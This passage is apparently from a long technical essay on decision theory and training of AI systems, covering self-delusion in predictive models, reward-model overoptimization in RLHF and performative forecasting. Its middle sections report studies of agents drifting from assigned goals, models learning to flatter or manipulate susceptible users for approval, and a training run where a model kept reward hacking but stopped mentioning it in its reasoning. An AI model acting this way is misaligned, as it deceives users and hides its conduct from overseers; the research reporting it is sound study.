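The two formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), which is how likely the expert is to take action a when θ is true. The expert's choice is very informative about θ, because this factor is 1 for the right box and 0 for the wrong one. When the model chooses without knowing θ, its choice carries no information about θ, so the factor must be left out. Before the box is opened, neither formula includes the last factor. The observed-action formula then gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in the chosen box, while the other leaves the probability at one half.

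The delusion can persist despite evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues also model a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert, who knows which arm is best, pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as an expert's, the pull counts 6 to 1 in favor of arm 3 over any other arm, and the loss counts only 3 to 1 against. The probability that arm 3 is best rises from 20% to 33%, and after five straight losses on arm 3 it reaches 89%. If the model updates only on the payouts and not on its own pulls, the probability falls to 8% after one loss and 0.1% after five.

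Each version ran three times for 20 rounds. One of the deluded runs pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, another settled mostly on a different wrong arm, and the third happened to find the best one. In the three runs that treated actions as interventions, 14 of the last 15 pulls were on the best arm.

### When the delusion matters

For a language model, θ is whatever the writer knew that the reader cannot see. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who write down an author's name have usually checked it, so the text now looks like it was written by someone who knows, and the model continues as if Maxwell's authorship were a fact.

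The error is small when the observations already reveal θ. A programming agent that runs its code and reads the error message gets strong external evidence, which soon outweighs anything it wrongly inferred from having written the code. A model answering from memory about an obscure paper gets no such evidence to correct its errors.

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. At each step of training, the model takes its own action, and an expert who knows θ then reveals the ideal action. The loss depends on the probability the model gave to the ideal action, but the history continues from the action the model took. The model therefore never learns to treat its own actions as if the expert had chosen them.

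This requires an expert to be available throughout training. Fixed records cannot replace the expert, because they do not show what would have happened after the model acted differently from the expert. Another record that begins with the model's action may come from a case with a different θ. Collecting more records of the same kind does not solve this, because the missing information is a potential outcome.

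### A good opening that other players waste

A model can also go wrong when nothing in the situation is hidden, because it misjudges who will choose its later actions. Douglas and colleagues show this with a three-round card game in which the player puts down a diamond or a heart each round. Playing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. Opening with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player does next. Opening with a diamond and playing a heart later always loses.

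Suppose a model learns from players who choose every card at random. A developer who wants it to play well can condition on winning, which means having the model predict what players do in the games they win. On average, four of every eight players open with a diamond, and one of those four plays three diamonds and wins. The other four open with a heart, and two of them win. One of the three winners opened with a diamond, so the conditioned model opens with a diamond one third of the time.

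After a diamond, it plays two more, because every winner who opened that way did. It therefore wins every game it opens with a diamond and half of the others:

⅓ · 1 + ⅔ · ½ = ⅔

The model could win every game by always opening with a diamond. It opens poorly because three quarters of the random players who opened with a diamond then wasted it, which this model would never do. Douglas and colleagues call this fault predictor-policy incoherence, meaning that the model chooses its present action as if a weaker player would choose the later ones. A larger model with more records of random play would open the same way, since one third is the correct prediction.

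### Retraining on the model's own actions

The fault shrinks if the developer collects games that the conditioned model has played, keeps the wins and trains on those. Diamond openings now always win, while heart openings still win half the time, so

new odds of a diamond = old odds · P(win | diamond) / P(win | heart) = old odds · 2

| Rounds of retraining | Games opened with a diamond | Games won |
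|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% |
| 6 | 97% | 98% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in any game with finitely many positions and moves and a single win-or-lose result at the end. The starting policy must give every move some chance in every position, because a move the policy never makes can't appear in the winning games. The proof also assumes that the model fits the winning games perfectly at each retraining.

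Retraining also corrects self-delusion, as long as the results it uses come from the world. If the model in the prize problem opens 100 boxes and someone records the contents, about 50 will hold frogs, and a model trained on those records will predict a prize half the time. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's own text goes into its next training set, that text will only confirm the model's delusions.

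Douglas and colleagues tested the fix in a game where the player opens a padlock by flipping 15 switches, one at a time, until they match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game, and the last five were random. A small model was trained on games played by experts who knew the whole code, so it could learn the first ten digits but had to guess the last five. The training games contained no guessing, and after flipping the last switches the model was far too confident that the lock would open.

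The researchers measured this overconfidence by the divergence between the model's predicted chance that the lock would open and the true chance, which is zero when the two agree. Training the model further on its own attempts, labeled with whether they had worked, reduced the divergence from 1.3863 to 0.1773. But the rate at which it found the right code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained only on random moves found the code 0.05% of the time. Most of the skill came from the experts' records, and retraining mainly corrected the model's predictions about itself.

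In tic-tac-toe, retraining improved play. A model trained on all 255,168 possible games, and conditioned on winning, scored 0.71 against a random opponent when it moved first, counting a draw as half a win. Two rounds of retraining on its own games raised this to 0.83. But the measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 after the first round, then rose to 4.63 after the second. In theory, incoherence is guaranteed to fall only in the long run, so these results are stronger evidence that retraining improves play than that it does so by reducing incoherence. The model was also tiny, with 2.7 million parameters.

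Keeping only the games that ended in wins makes a predictor coherent as an agent, but it also creates a loop that selects the model for the effects of its actions. Consequence-invariant training is meant to avoid this kind of selection.

### Luck that looks like skill

Conditioning on winning has another weakness, which affects methods such as the Decision Transformer. These methods train a model to predict actions from the situation and the return, meaning the total reward that followed. To use the model, a developer specifies a high return and carries out the actions the model predicts.

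Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show what goes wrong when the return depends partly on chance. In their example, the records contain equal numbers of three choices. A safe option always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, because its losses are so large. Another gamble never pays exactly 1. Among 300 records, 100 people who played safe and 50 who gambled got a return of 1. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is

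⅔ · 1 + ⅓ · (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

Conditioning on the requested return leaves out the losing gambles, because they did not end with that return. Collecting more records does not correct this, because the proportions stay the same. Ortega and colleagues describe the general mistake as another delusion. Choosing a goal is an action, so it provides no evidence about facts that nobody has yet discovered. A model that conditions on reaching the goal wrongly treats the goal as evidence about those facts.

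Retraining on the model's own play would fix the problem in this example. If the developer kept only the attempts that returned 1, the odds of playing safe would double with each round of retraining, as they did for diamonds. But the model would have to gamble for real while it learned, and people often use old records because such trials are expensive or dangerous.

Paster and colleagues therefore try to separate luck from skill within the records. Their method, ESPER, sorts past attempts into groups so that knowing an attempt's group helps predict the player's actions but not the environment's responses. It then replaces each attempt's return with its group's average and trains a model to predict actions from that average. In the gambling example, all attempts at the same gamble, both wins and losses, can form one group, and that group's average return is poor.

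They compared this with ordinary return conditioning and with conservative Q-learning, an established method that estimates the value of each action. The best possible average score was 1 in all three tasks:

| Task | Return conditioning | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an erratic opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| A simplified version of the puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

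Elsewhere in the paper, the best Connect Four score for return conditioning is 0.2, which would make the gap larger. In the game 2048, training on all 5 million frames instead of 5% of them improved ESPER but not return conditioning. However, ESPER has to learn how the environment behaves, so it may fail where that is hard to predict. Its training is also sensitive to the settings a developer chooses.

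Paster and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, a model of a decision maker can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that the goal was reached reveals nothing about how chance events turned out. In most real settings, "win this game" doesn't meet this condition, but "play like someone who wins 80% of such games" can.

### Whether language models still copy themselves

Developers now train language models extensively with reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and becomes more likely to repeat actions that are rewarded. This trains the model on its own actions, so if the theory is right, these faults should fade as training proceeds.

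*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Google's Gemma 2 models with a text version of the gambling machine. Each model saw a history of button presses and rewards in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its rewards. The largest, with 27 billion, did so 14% of the time. Training the smallest model with reinforcement learning on its own attempts reduced how often it copied the most frequent button from 70% to 35% when the history held ten repetitions or fewer, but copying remained common after long runs of repetition.

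Greater size removed the copying, but the large model was still not a good decision maker. When the researchers asked it to work out the best choice with a standard formula, 87% of its calculations were right. Even when it calculated correctly, it chose the button the formula gave only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases, it chose the best button among those it had already tried.

The strongest evidence that models react to their own mistakes comes from an experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). The models had a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many common words. At every turn, they received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Their error rate per step rose as the task went on. Even at a constant rate of 1%, a model would have only about a 50% chance of getting through 69 steps without a mistake.

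To find out why, they gave the models made-up histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each turn by whether the total had changed by the right amount, so an old mistake did not automatically make a new answer wrong. Models that answered directly did worse the more errors their histories contained. Making the models bigger did not help, and even those with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when the history was correct, did worse as the errors increased.

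Versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The reinforcement learning may explain this, but Sinha and colleagues point to another possible cause. The software deleted the models' reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer to their old answers in their new reasoning. Removing old turns from the history also helped models without this training. The experiment therefore does not show whether the models had learned to ignore their mistakes or just handled each turn separately.

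The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) gave Qwen3 models the easier task of adding 1 to a written counter, and they kept the counter accurate where they had failed to keep an accurate running total.

Sinha and colleagues also reviewed published failures of agents on three more realistic tests. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research tasks, 33% on WebShop, a shopping simulation, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text. These figures are rough because deciding which step counts as a mistake in these tasks takes judgment, and an agent can repeat itself simply because it hasn't found a better option.

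### Goal drift over long tasks

Gradually abandoning an assigned goal is a more serious problem than a failure of skill such as repeating an arithmetic slip. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this in a simulated investment firm. Each agent managed a portfolio and was told either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions, and the available stocks suited one goal or the other. The agent then received emails and news stories pressuring it to pursue the opposite goal, but none ordered it to switch.

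The drift score measures how much the share of the budget going into the right stocks falls under pressure, compared with a run without pressure. If the share drops from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Over 30 simulated quarters, with instructions that simply stated the goal, four models from 2024 scored 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the models that this was their "one and only goal" removed nearly all the drift.

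In a harder version, the agents had to pursue profit for a while, as a means to an end, and then return to cutting emissions. Most of them drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after a profit phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held. All the models were worse at selling old holdings than at buying the right new ones.

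*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests with newer models. Under pressure alone, every model except GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, stayed at essentially zero drift for 30 quarters. In another test, each model took over from GPT-4o mini after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered reliably, and in a longer version with a planned change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did.

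Some of this may not be drift. In the longer version, many models invested new money correctly but left the old holdings alone. GPT-5 mini did not follow its goal fully until the researchers told it explicitly that the whole budget included existing stocks. An agent that misunderstands what it may sell can get the same score as one that has abandoned its goal. In the pressure test, all the takeovers continued a single run by GPT-4o mini, so they show how the models respond to that history rather than how often they would inherit drift in general.

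### Do agents continue the pattern of their own actions?

Arike and colleagues suggest that agents drift mainly because they match patterns in what they have already done. They tested this by changing the agent's history. When they replaced the profit phase with a single meaningless message of the same length, most drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's past actions with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. But an agent that copies random strings cannot use its trading tools and automatically gets the worst score. The result shows that models imitate the form of their past outputs, but it does not show that they adopt a goal from them. Most of the correlations with ordinary drift were also not statistically significant, and the researchers call this evidence "only suggestive".

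Menon and colleagues ran a better test. They let a model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then edited its original instructions to say that the goal was low emissions, so its past actions conflicted with its instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. So a model's past actions can keep it pursuing an old goal, but this depends heavily on the model.

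The pattern explanation doesn't easily account for how drift starts. If an agent has bought the right stocks for ten quarters, copying its past behavior would keep it buying the right ones. Arike and colleagues themselves use this point to explain why firm instructions work so well under pressure but much less well when the agent has to change direction. Something else has to cause the first wrong purchase, after which the pattern can make it harder to go back.

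One possible cause of goal drift is the values a model acquired in training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents instructions that favored one side of a conflict between values. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 broke the instructions more often when these went against values such as security and privacy. If the agents had only been continuing a pattern, the side the instructions favored should not have mattered. Violations also became more common under outside pressure and as the history grew longer, so the effects of these causes seem to add up.

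Values do not fully explain drift either. Menon and colleagues simulated an emergency room in which agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and deaths in the queue pressured them to treat the sickest first. Most people would probably welcome drift toward treating the sickest first, yet most of the newer models kept to the insurance rule. When models took over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed much lasting drift.

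The evidence fits an account in which pressure, unclear instructions or trained values start the drift and the agent's history sustains it. The clearest support for the role of history comes from the experiments with running totals and edited instructions, where researchers changed the history and the behavior changed. That support is strongest for models that answer without reasoning first. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may resist drift better.

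It is also unclear whether the affected agents are deluded in the sense of the prize problem. An agent that keeps buying profitable stocks may be copying its earlier purchases, or it may treat them as a sign that its employer wants profit, just as the model with the boxes treats its choice as a sign of where the prize is. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by telling the agent that a faulty program made the earlier purchases. That should remove the delusion, because a faulty program's purchases are not evidence of what the employer wants, but it might do little to stop copying.

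The cause of an agent's errors affects which remedy is worth trying. Deleting old turns reduced errors in the running totals, because a model needed only the latest total to continue. But a developer can't safely delete old turns if an investment agent needs them to determine when to change goals. If the agent misreads its own actions, the developer could keep the history and label who did what and why. Neither remedy would help much if an agent breaks an instruction because the instruction conflicts with values the agent learned in training.

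## Turning a model of human approval into a goal

An agent made by imitation copies people's mistakes along with their skills, and developers often want something better. For most tasks nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. So developers train a reward model to predict these preferences, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

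### From comparisons to a score

A developer starts with a language model, π₀, that already follows instructions fairly well. It writes two answers, y and y′, to each of many prompts x, and a person picks the better one. The reward model r̂ gives every answer a number, and the difference between two numbers determines how often people should prefer one answer to the other:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′)))

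This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. An answer wins 73% of the time if its score is 1 point higher, and 88% of the time if its score is 2 points higher. Training minimises the average, over all recorded comparisons, of

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

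With enough data, the best-fitting scores reproduce how often people prefer each answer. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, the two scores differ by 0.85 points. The comparisons do not show whether the other 30% were nearly indifferent or thought the more popular answer was dangerous.

The developer then uses the reward model as the objective for a policy π, which starts as a copy of π₀. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual aim is to maximize

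average of r̂(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the new policy's answers. It measures how far the policy has moved from the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged. It draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score.

### Prediction error and regret

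The reward model was trained to be right on average over the answers that π₀ produced. The policy is then optimized to produce the answer with the highest score, which may be excellent or may be one that the reward model badly overrates.

Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers, and π₀ is equally likely to give each of them. The reward model scores 999 of them correctly, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, but gives a 10 to the last one, which is worthless. Its mean error is 10/1,000, or 0.01, and its scores have a correlation of 0.65 with the true values. Yet a policy that maximizes the score always gives the worthless answer and earns nothing, while π₀ earned about 0.5. Best-of-n sampling shows what happens on the way there:

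| Answers drawn | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.85 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 6.69 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 9.94 | 0.01 |

Some selection helps a lot, because the worthless answer rarely turns up in a small sample. But with more selection, the score keeps rising after the true value has started to fall, so a developer who watches only the score will not know when to stop.

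A low enough prediction error does guarantee low regret under certain conditions. Suppose the number of possible answers is finite and π₀ gives each of them with a probability of at least p. If the reward model's mean error is E, then the policy that maximizes its score satisfies

regret ≤ E / p

The policy can choose a worse answer over the best one only if the errors on those two answers add up to at least the difference in their true values. Each answer has a probability of at least p, so errors that add up to e contribute at least p · e to the mean error.

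In the example, E/p is 10, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1. To guarantee regret below 0.1, the mean error would have to be below 0.0001. A language model can write so many different paragraphs that p is close to zero, and then no realistic error is low enough. At any mean error above zero, a worthless answer can have the highest score if it is rare enough.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a related limit that applies to every method of choosing answers with an imperfect reward model. Let ε² be the mean squared error on answers from π₀. Let C measure how poorly π₀ covers the good answers. If there is a single best answer, C is 1 divided by the probability that π₀ gives it. In the worst case, regret is at least

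¼ · √(C · ε²)

With a mean squared error of 0.0001 and a best answer that π₀ gives once in 10,000 tries, this is 0.25.

Ordinary training may never reach the worst case. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze a simplified policy with one prompt. In the simplest version, training changes an answer's logit, the number that determines its probability, at a rate of

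π(y) · (r̂(y) − average score)

In the example, the worthless answer's logit at first rises about 19 times as fast as the best answer's. But if π₀ gave the worthless answer only once in a billion tries, training would probably end before the error mattered. Scoring a common but mediocre answer too low can even help, by stopping the policy from settling on it. The harm from an error therefore depends on where the policy starts and how long training lasts, as well as on the reward model.

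### Evidence of overoptimization

Overoptimization is training against a reward model past the point where true quality starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it at OpenAI. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models. When they optimized against the smaller models, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, with d as the square root of the KL divergence, the results fitted

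gold score = d · (a − b · d)

which peaks at d = a/(2b). They chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for samples of up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data led to better gold scores. But as *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, the gold standard was itself a model, so applying these results to human judgments takes a further step.

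More data helps surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M explained 99% of the variation in the best gold score, while a straight line explained 57%. By this formula, 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. Doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more units of KL divergence.

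In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the model's accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points after training. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also became 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. On another set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while the training reward rose. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01, but KL divergence is often logged as an average per token, which understates the change in a whole answer.

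Developers can't avoid the problem just by dropping the separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons. Correcting for answer length did not remove it.

However, quality does not have to fall. As with estimates of an action's effects, errors such as 5 extra points for every answer do no harm, because they leave the ranking intact. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses an example of this kind to argue that the effect on quality depends on which answers the errors favor. In one case it cites, a revised prompt raised a score for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking the expected wording, but the system became no more precise at finding defects. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes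 a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies.

### Training on users' reactions

Companies can also train chatbots on feedback from their own users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become flattering and too ready to endorse users' doubts and impulses. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Small trials with users had looked positive, as one would expect if users liked being flattered. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

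A Berkeley-led team tested this more directly in 2024 by training language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly.

Average approval can hide manipulation that targets a few users. Suppose 60% of users approve of an honest answer, while a manipulative answer wins approval from 90% of susceptible users but only 20% of the others. If 2% of users are susceptible, a model that manipulates everyone gets about 21% approval, so training discourages that. A model that manipulates only the susceptible users and answers the rest honestly gets 60.6%, which is slightly better than honesty, but someone monitoring the average would hardly notice the difference.

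These models gain approval by affecting the people who give it, much as a recommender can gain clicks by changing its users' tastes. Bengio and colleagues object to this kind of selection in RLHF. The 2024 experiments show that training can find such strategies, but not how often it does so in commercial products, because simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists agreeing with the user, padding answers and inventing reasoning as strategies that raise a model's score without improving its work, and reports that overoptimization persists across current training methods.

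### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. If training also penalizes those signs, a model can avoid the penalty either by reward hacking less or by no longer mentioning it in its reasoning.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

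*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report, which also says that features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, although the run was small and not part of any production model. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

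The penalty also damaged the evidence developers would have used to check whether it was working. Someone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the model was behaving much better.

### Limits on optimization

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy among answers that the reward model can judge. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

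π₀(y) · e^(r̂(y)/β)

In the example with 1,000 answers, β = 1 is too weak, and the policy gives the worthless answer 93% of the time. With β = 3.5, it gives that answer only 1.5% of the time, but it also learns little about which of the others are better. Its average true value is 0.52, barely above the original 0.50, and no other value of β does better. Best-of-30 sampling reached 0.94 because it uses only the order of the scores, so a score of 10 does no more damage than a score of 1.1.

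Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show when a KL penalty can fail completely. Suppose one answer in a million is mistakenly scored 10,000. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises its average score by about 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.006. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls slowly as its size grows, a policy can get an arbitrarily high score with almost no divergence and no gain in quality. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes quality rise without limit.

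Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that both appeared to be light-tailed. But they doubt that real errors are independent of quality, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked so far. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend penalizing the χ² divergence instead. This is the average of the ratio π(y)/π₀(y), minus 1, whereas the KL divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm. If a policy always gives an answer that the original policy gives one time in 1,000, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the χ² divergence is 999, so the χ² penalty is much harsher on a policy that concentrates on rare answers. In the example, the χ² penalty allows an average true value of up to 0.78. Laidlaw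 and colleagues prove that a strong enough χ² penalty guarantees an improvement over the original policy if the scores and true values are correlated under that policy. It also worked better than the usual penalty in their tests, which included simulations of traffic and blood sugar control.

Capping the scores can help even more. If the developer knows that no answer is worth more than 1 and caps scores there, a KL penalty of the right strength gives 0.94. But the developer needs an independent measure of true quality to find the right strength for any of these limits. A limit also holds back real improvement, because a very good answer that π₀ almost never gives looks just like an error.

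### Better reward models

A developer can also correct the reward model as training proceeds. Once the policy starts giving the worthless answer, a person is likely to reject it, and retraining the reward model on that judgment lowers the answer's score. The policy then shifts to the next most overrated answer, so the developer must keep collecting comparisons.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes reweighting old comparisons to match the new policy's answers. Like the inverse weighting of child-welfare calls, this can't help with kinds of answers missing from the old data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead feeds information about the policy's internal state to the reward model, so that the scores adapt as the policy changes. Neither method corrects the human raters' own mistakes.

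Another approach is to estimate how uncertain each score is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes how developers often do this with an ensemble of separately trained reward models. If five models score an answer 10, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, a cautious developer can use the lowest score and ignore the 10. But an ensemble reveals only the errors on which its models disagree. If the raters all liked confident answers, five reward models trained on their choices will all overrate confidence. Huang and colleagues used a different cautious way to choose answers, related to the χ² penalty. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n sampling eventually fell as the number of samples grew, while their method's accuracy did not.

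For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so the developer doesn't need a model of approval. The developer can reward a coding agent for passing tests and a mathematics model for getting the right final result. These rewards are harder to manipulate than a person's judgment, but Shang and colleagues point out that they are still proxies. Tests cover only some of what a program should do, and a check on the final result usually ignores the steps that led to it. If a model is much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones, giving partial credit may cause training to settle on the partly correct ones. No program can check whether a letter of condolence is kind or whether advice is wise.

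### Whether approval was the right target

All these repairs help a policy earn approval that people would actually give, but they do not ensure that people approve of the right things, which is a question of construct validity. *The Veto Variable* cites a survey of RLHF that treats inconsistent and inexpert raters as a fundamental limitation rather than an engineering defect.

Suppose raters compare a correct but hesitant answer with a confident answer that contains a subtle mistake. The 40% who notice the mistake choose the correct answer, and the rest choose the confident one. A perfect reward model will predict this split and score the wrong answer 0.41 points higher. A policy that maximizes the score will then give the wrong answer every time, even though 40% of raters rejected it.

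A model of medical costs could likewise predict its target perfectly and still select the wrong patients. In both cases, a developer needs evidence from outside the training data. *Better Call Reward* could show that its model had become worse because the legal questions had known answers. Raters with more time or fact-checking tools would notice more mistakes and improve the 60% figure. For advice about a career or a medical treatment, the evidence may take years to arrive, and by then the advice will have influenced it.

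## Scoring a forecaster whose forecasts have effects

A system that learns from people's approval can gain by influencing those people. One way to avoid this might be to build an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, and score it on whether its answers come true. The informal argument is that such a system has no stake in what happens. Its developers score it only for accuracy, so it does best by answering honestly, and because each question has one true answer, an honest system has no choice about what to say.

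Developers who try to score models only on accuracy may fail, because outer loops and other hidden incentives can favor models for the effects they have. Even if developers succeed, the rest of the argument assumes that forecasts do not affect what they forecast.

### Why accuracy usually rewards honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Here are two common rules for a forecast that gives an event the probability p:

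| Rule | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | log p | log(1 − p) |
| Quadratic | 1 − (1 − p)² | 1 − p² |

Language models learn to predict text by maximizing the logarithmic score.

Let S(p, q) be the expected score of the forecast p when the true probability is q. A scoring rule is strictly proper if S(p, q) is highest only when p equals q. Suppose an event has a 70% chance. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 70% scores −0.61 on average, 60% scores −0.63 and 90% scores −0.76, so a forecaster who cannot affect the event does best by reporting the true probability.

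Honest forecasters still score better on some questions than on others. An honest forecast of 50% averages −0.69, and one of 90% averages −0.33. This does no harm if the forecaster has no control over the questions, but a forecaster who can influence events scores better by making them easier to predict, as with the biased coin.

Write G(p) for the expected score of an honest forecast p. Every strictly proper rule for a yes-or-no event has the form

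S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p) · (q − p)

where G is a curve that bends upwards and g is its slope. The slope also equals the score if the event happens minus the score if it does not, so g(p) is the forecaster's stake in the event. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of 90% gives the forecaster 2.2 points more if the event happens. Only a forecast of 50% gives no stake at all. The claim that a forecaster has no stake in the world is therefore wrong for almost every forecast, although the stake is harmless if the forecaster can do nothing about the outcome.

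### A newspaper predicts a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example much like Merton's bank. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability of a run is then

f(p) = p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

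The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so these three forecasts are fixed points and come true exactly. The table shows their logarithmic scores, along with those of two forecasts that are slightly wrong:

| Forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.6% | −0.301 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.325 |
| 97% | 94% | −0.252 |

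Among the honest forecasts, 10% and 90% score equally well, and both score better than 60%. The score therefore gives no reason to prefer the forecast that makes the bank likely to survive over the one that makes it likely to fail. A forecaster can give any of these forecasts and still be honest, but the choice affects whether the bank survives.

The same thing happens under any strictly proper rule. Because G bends upwards, a fixed point between two others never has the highest score of the three. So the honest forecast that scores best on a yes-or-no question is always the lowest or highest fixed point.

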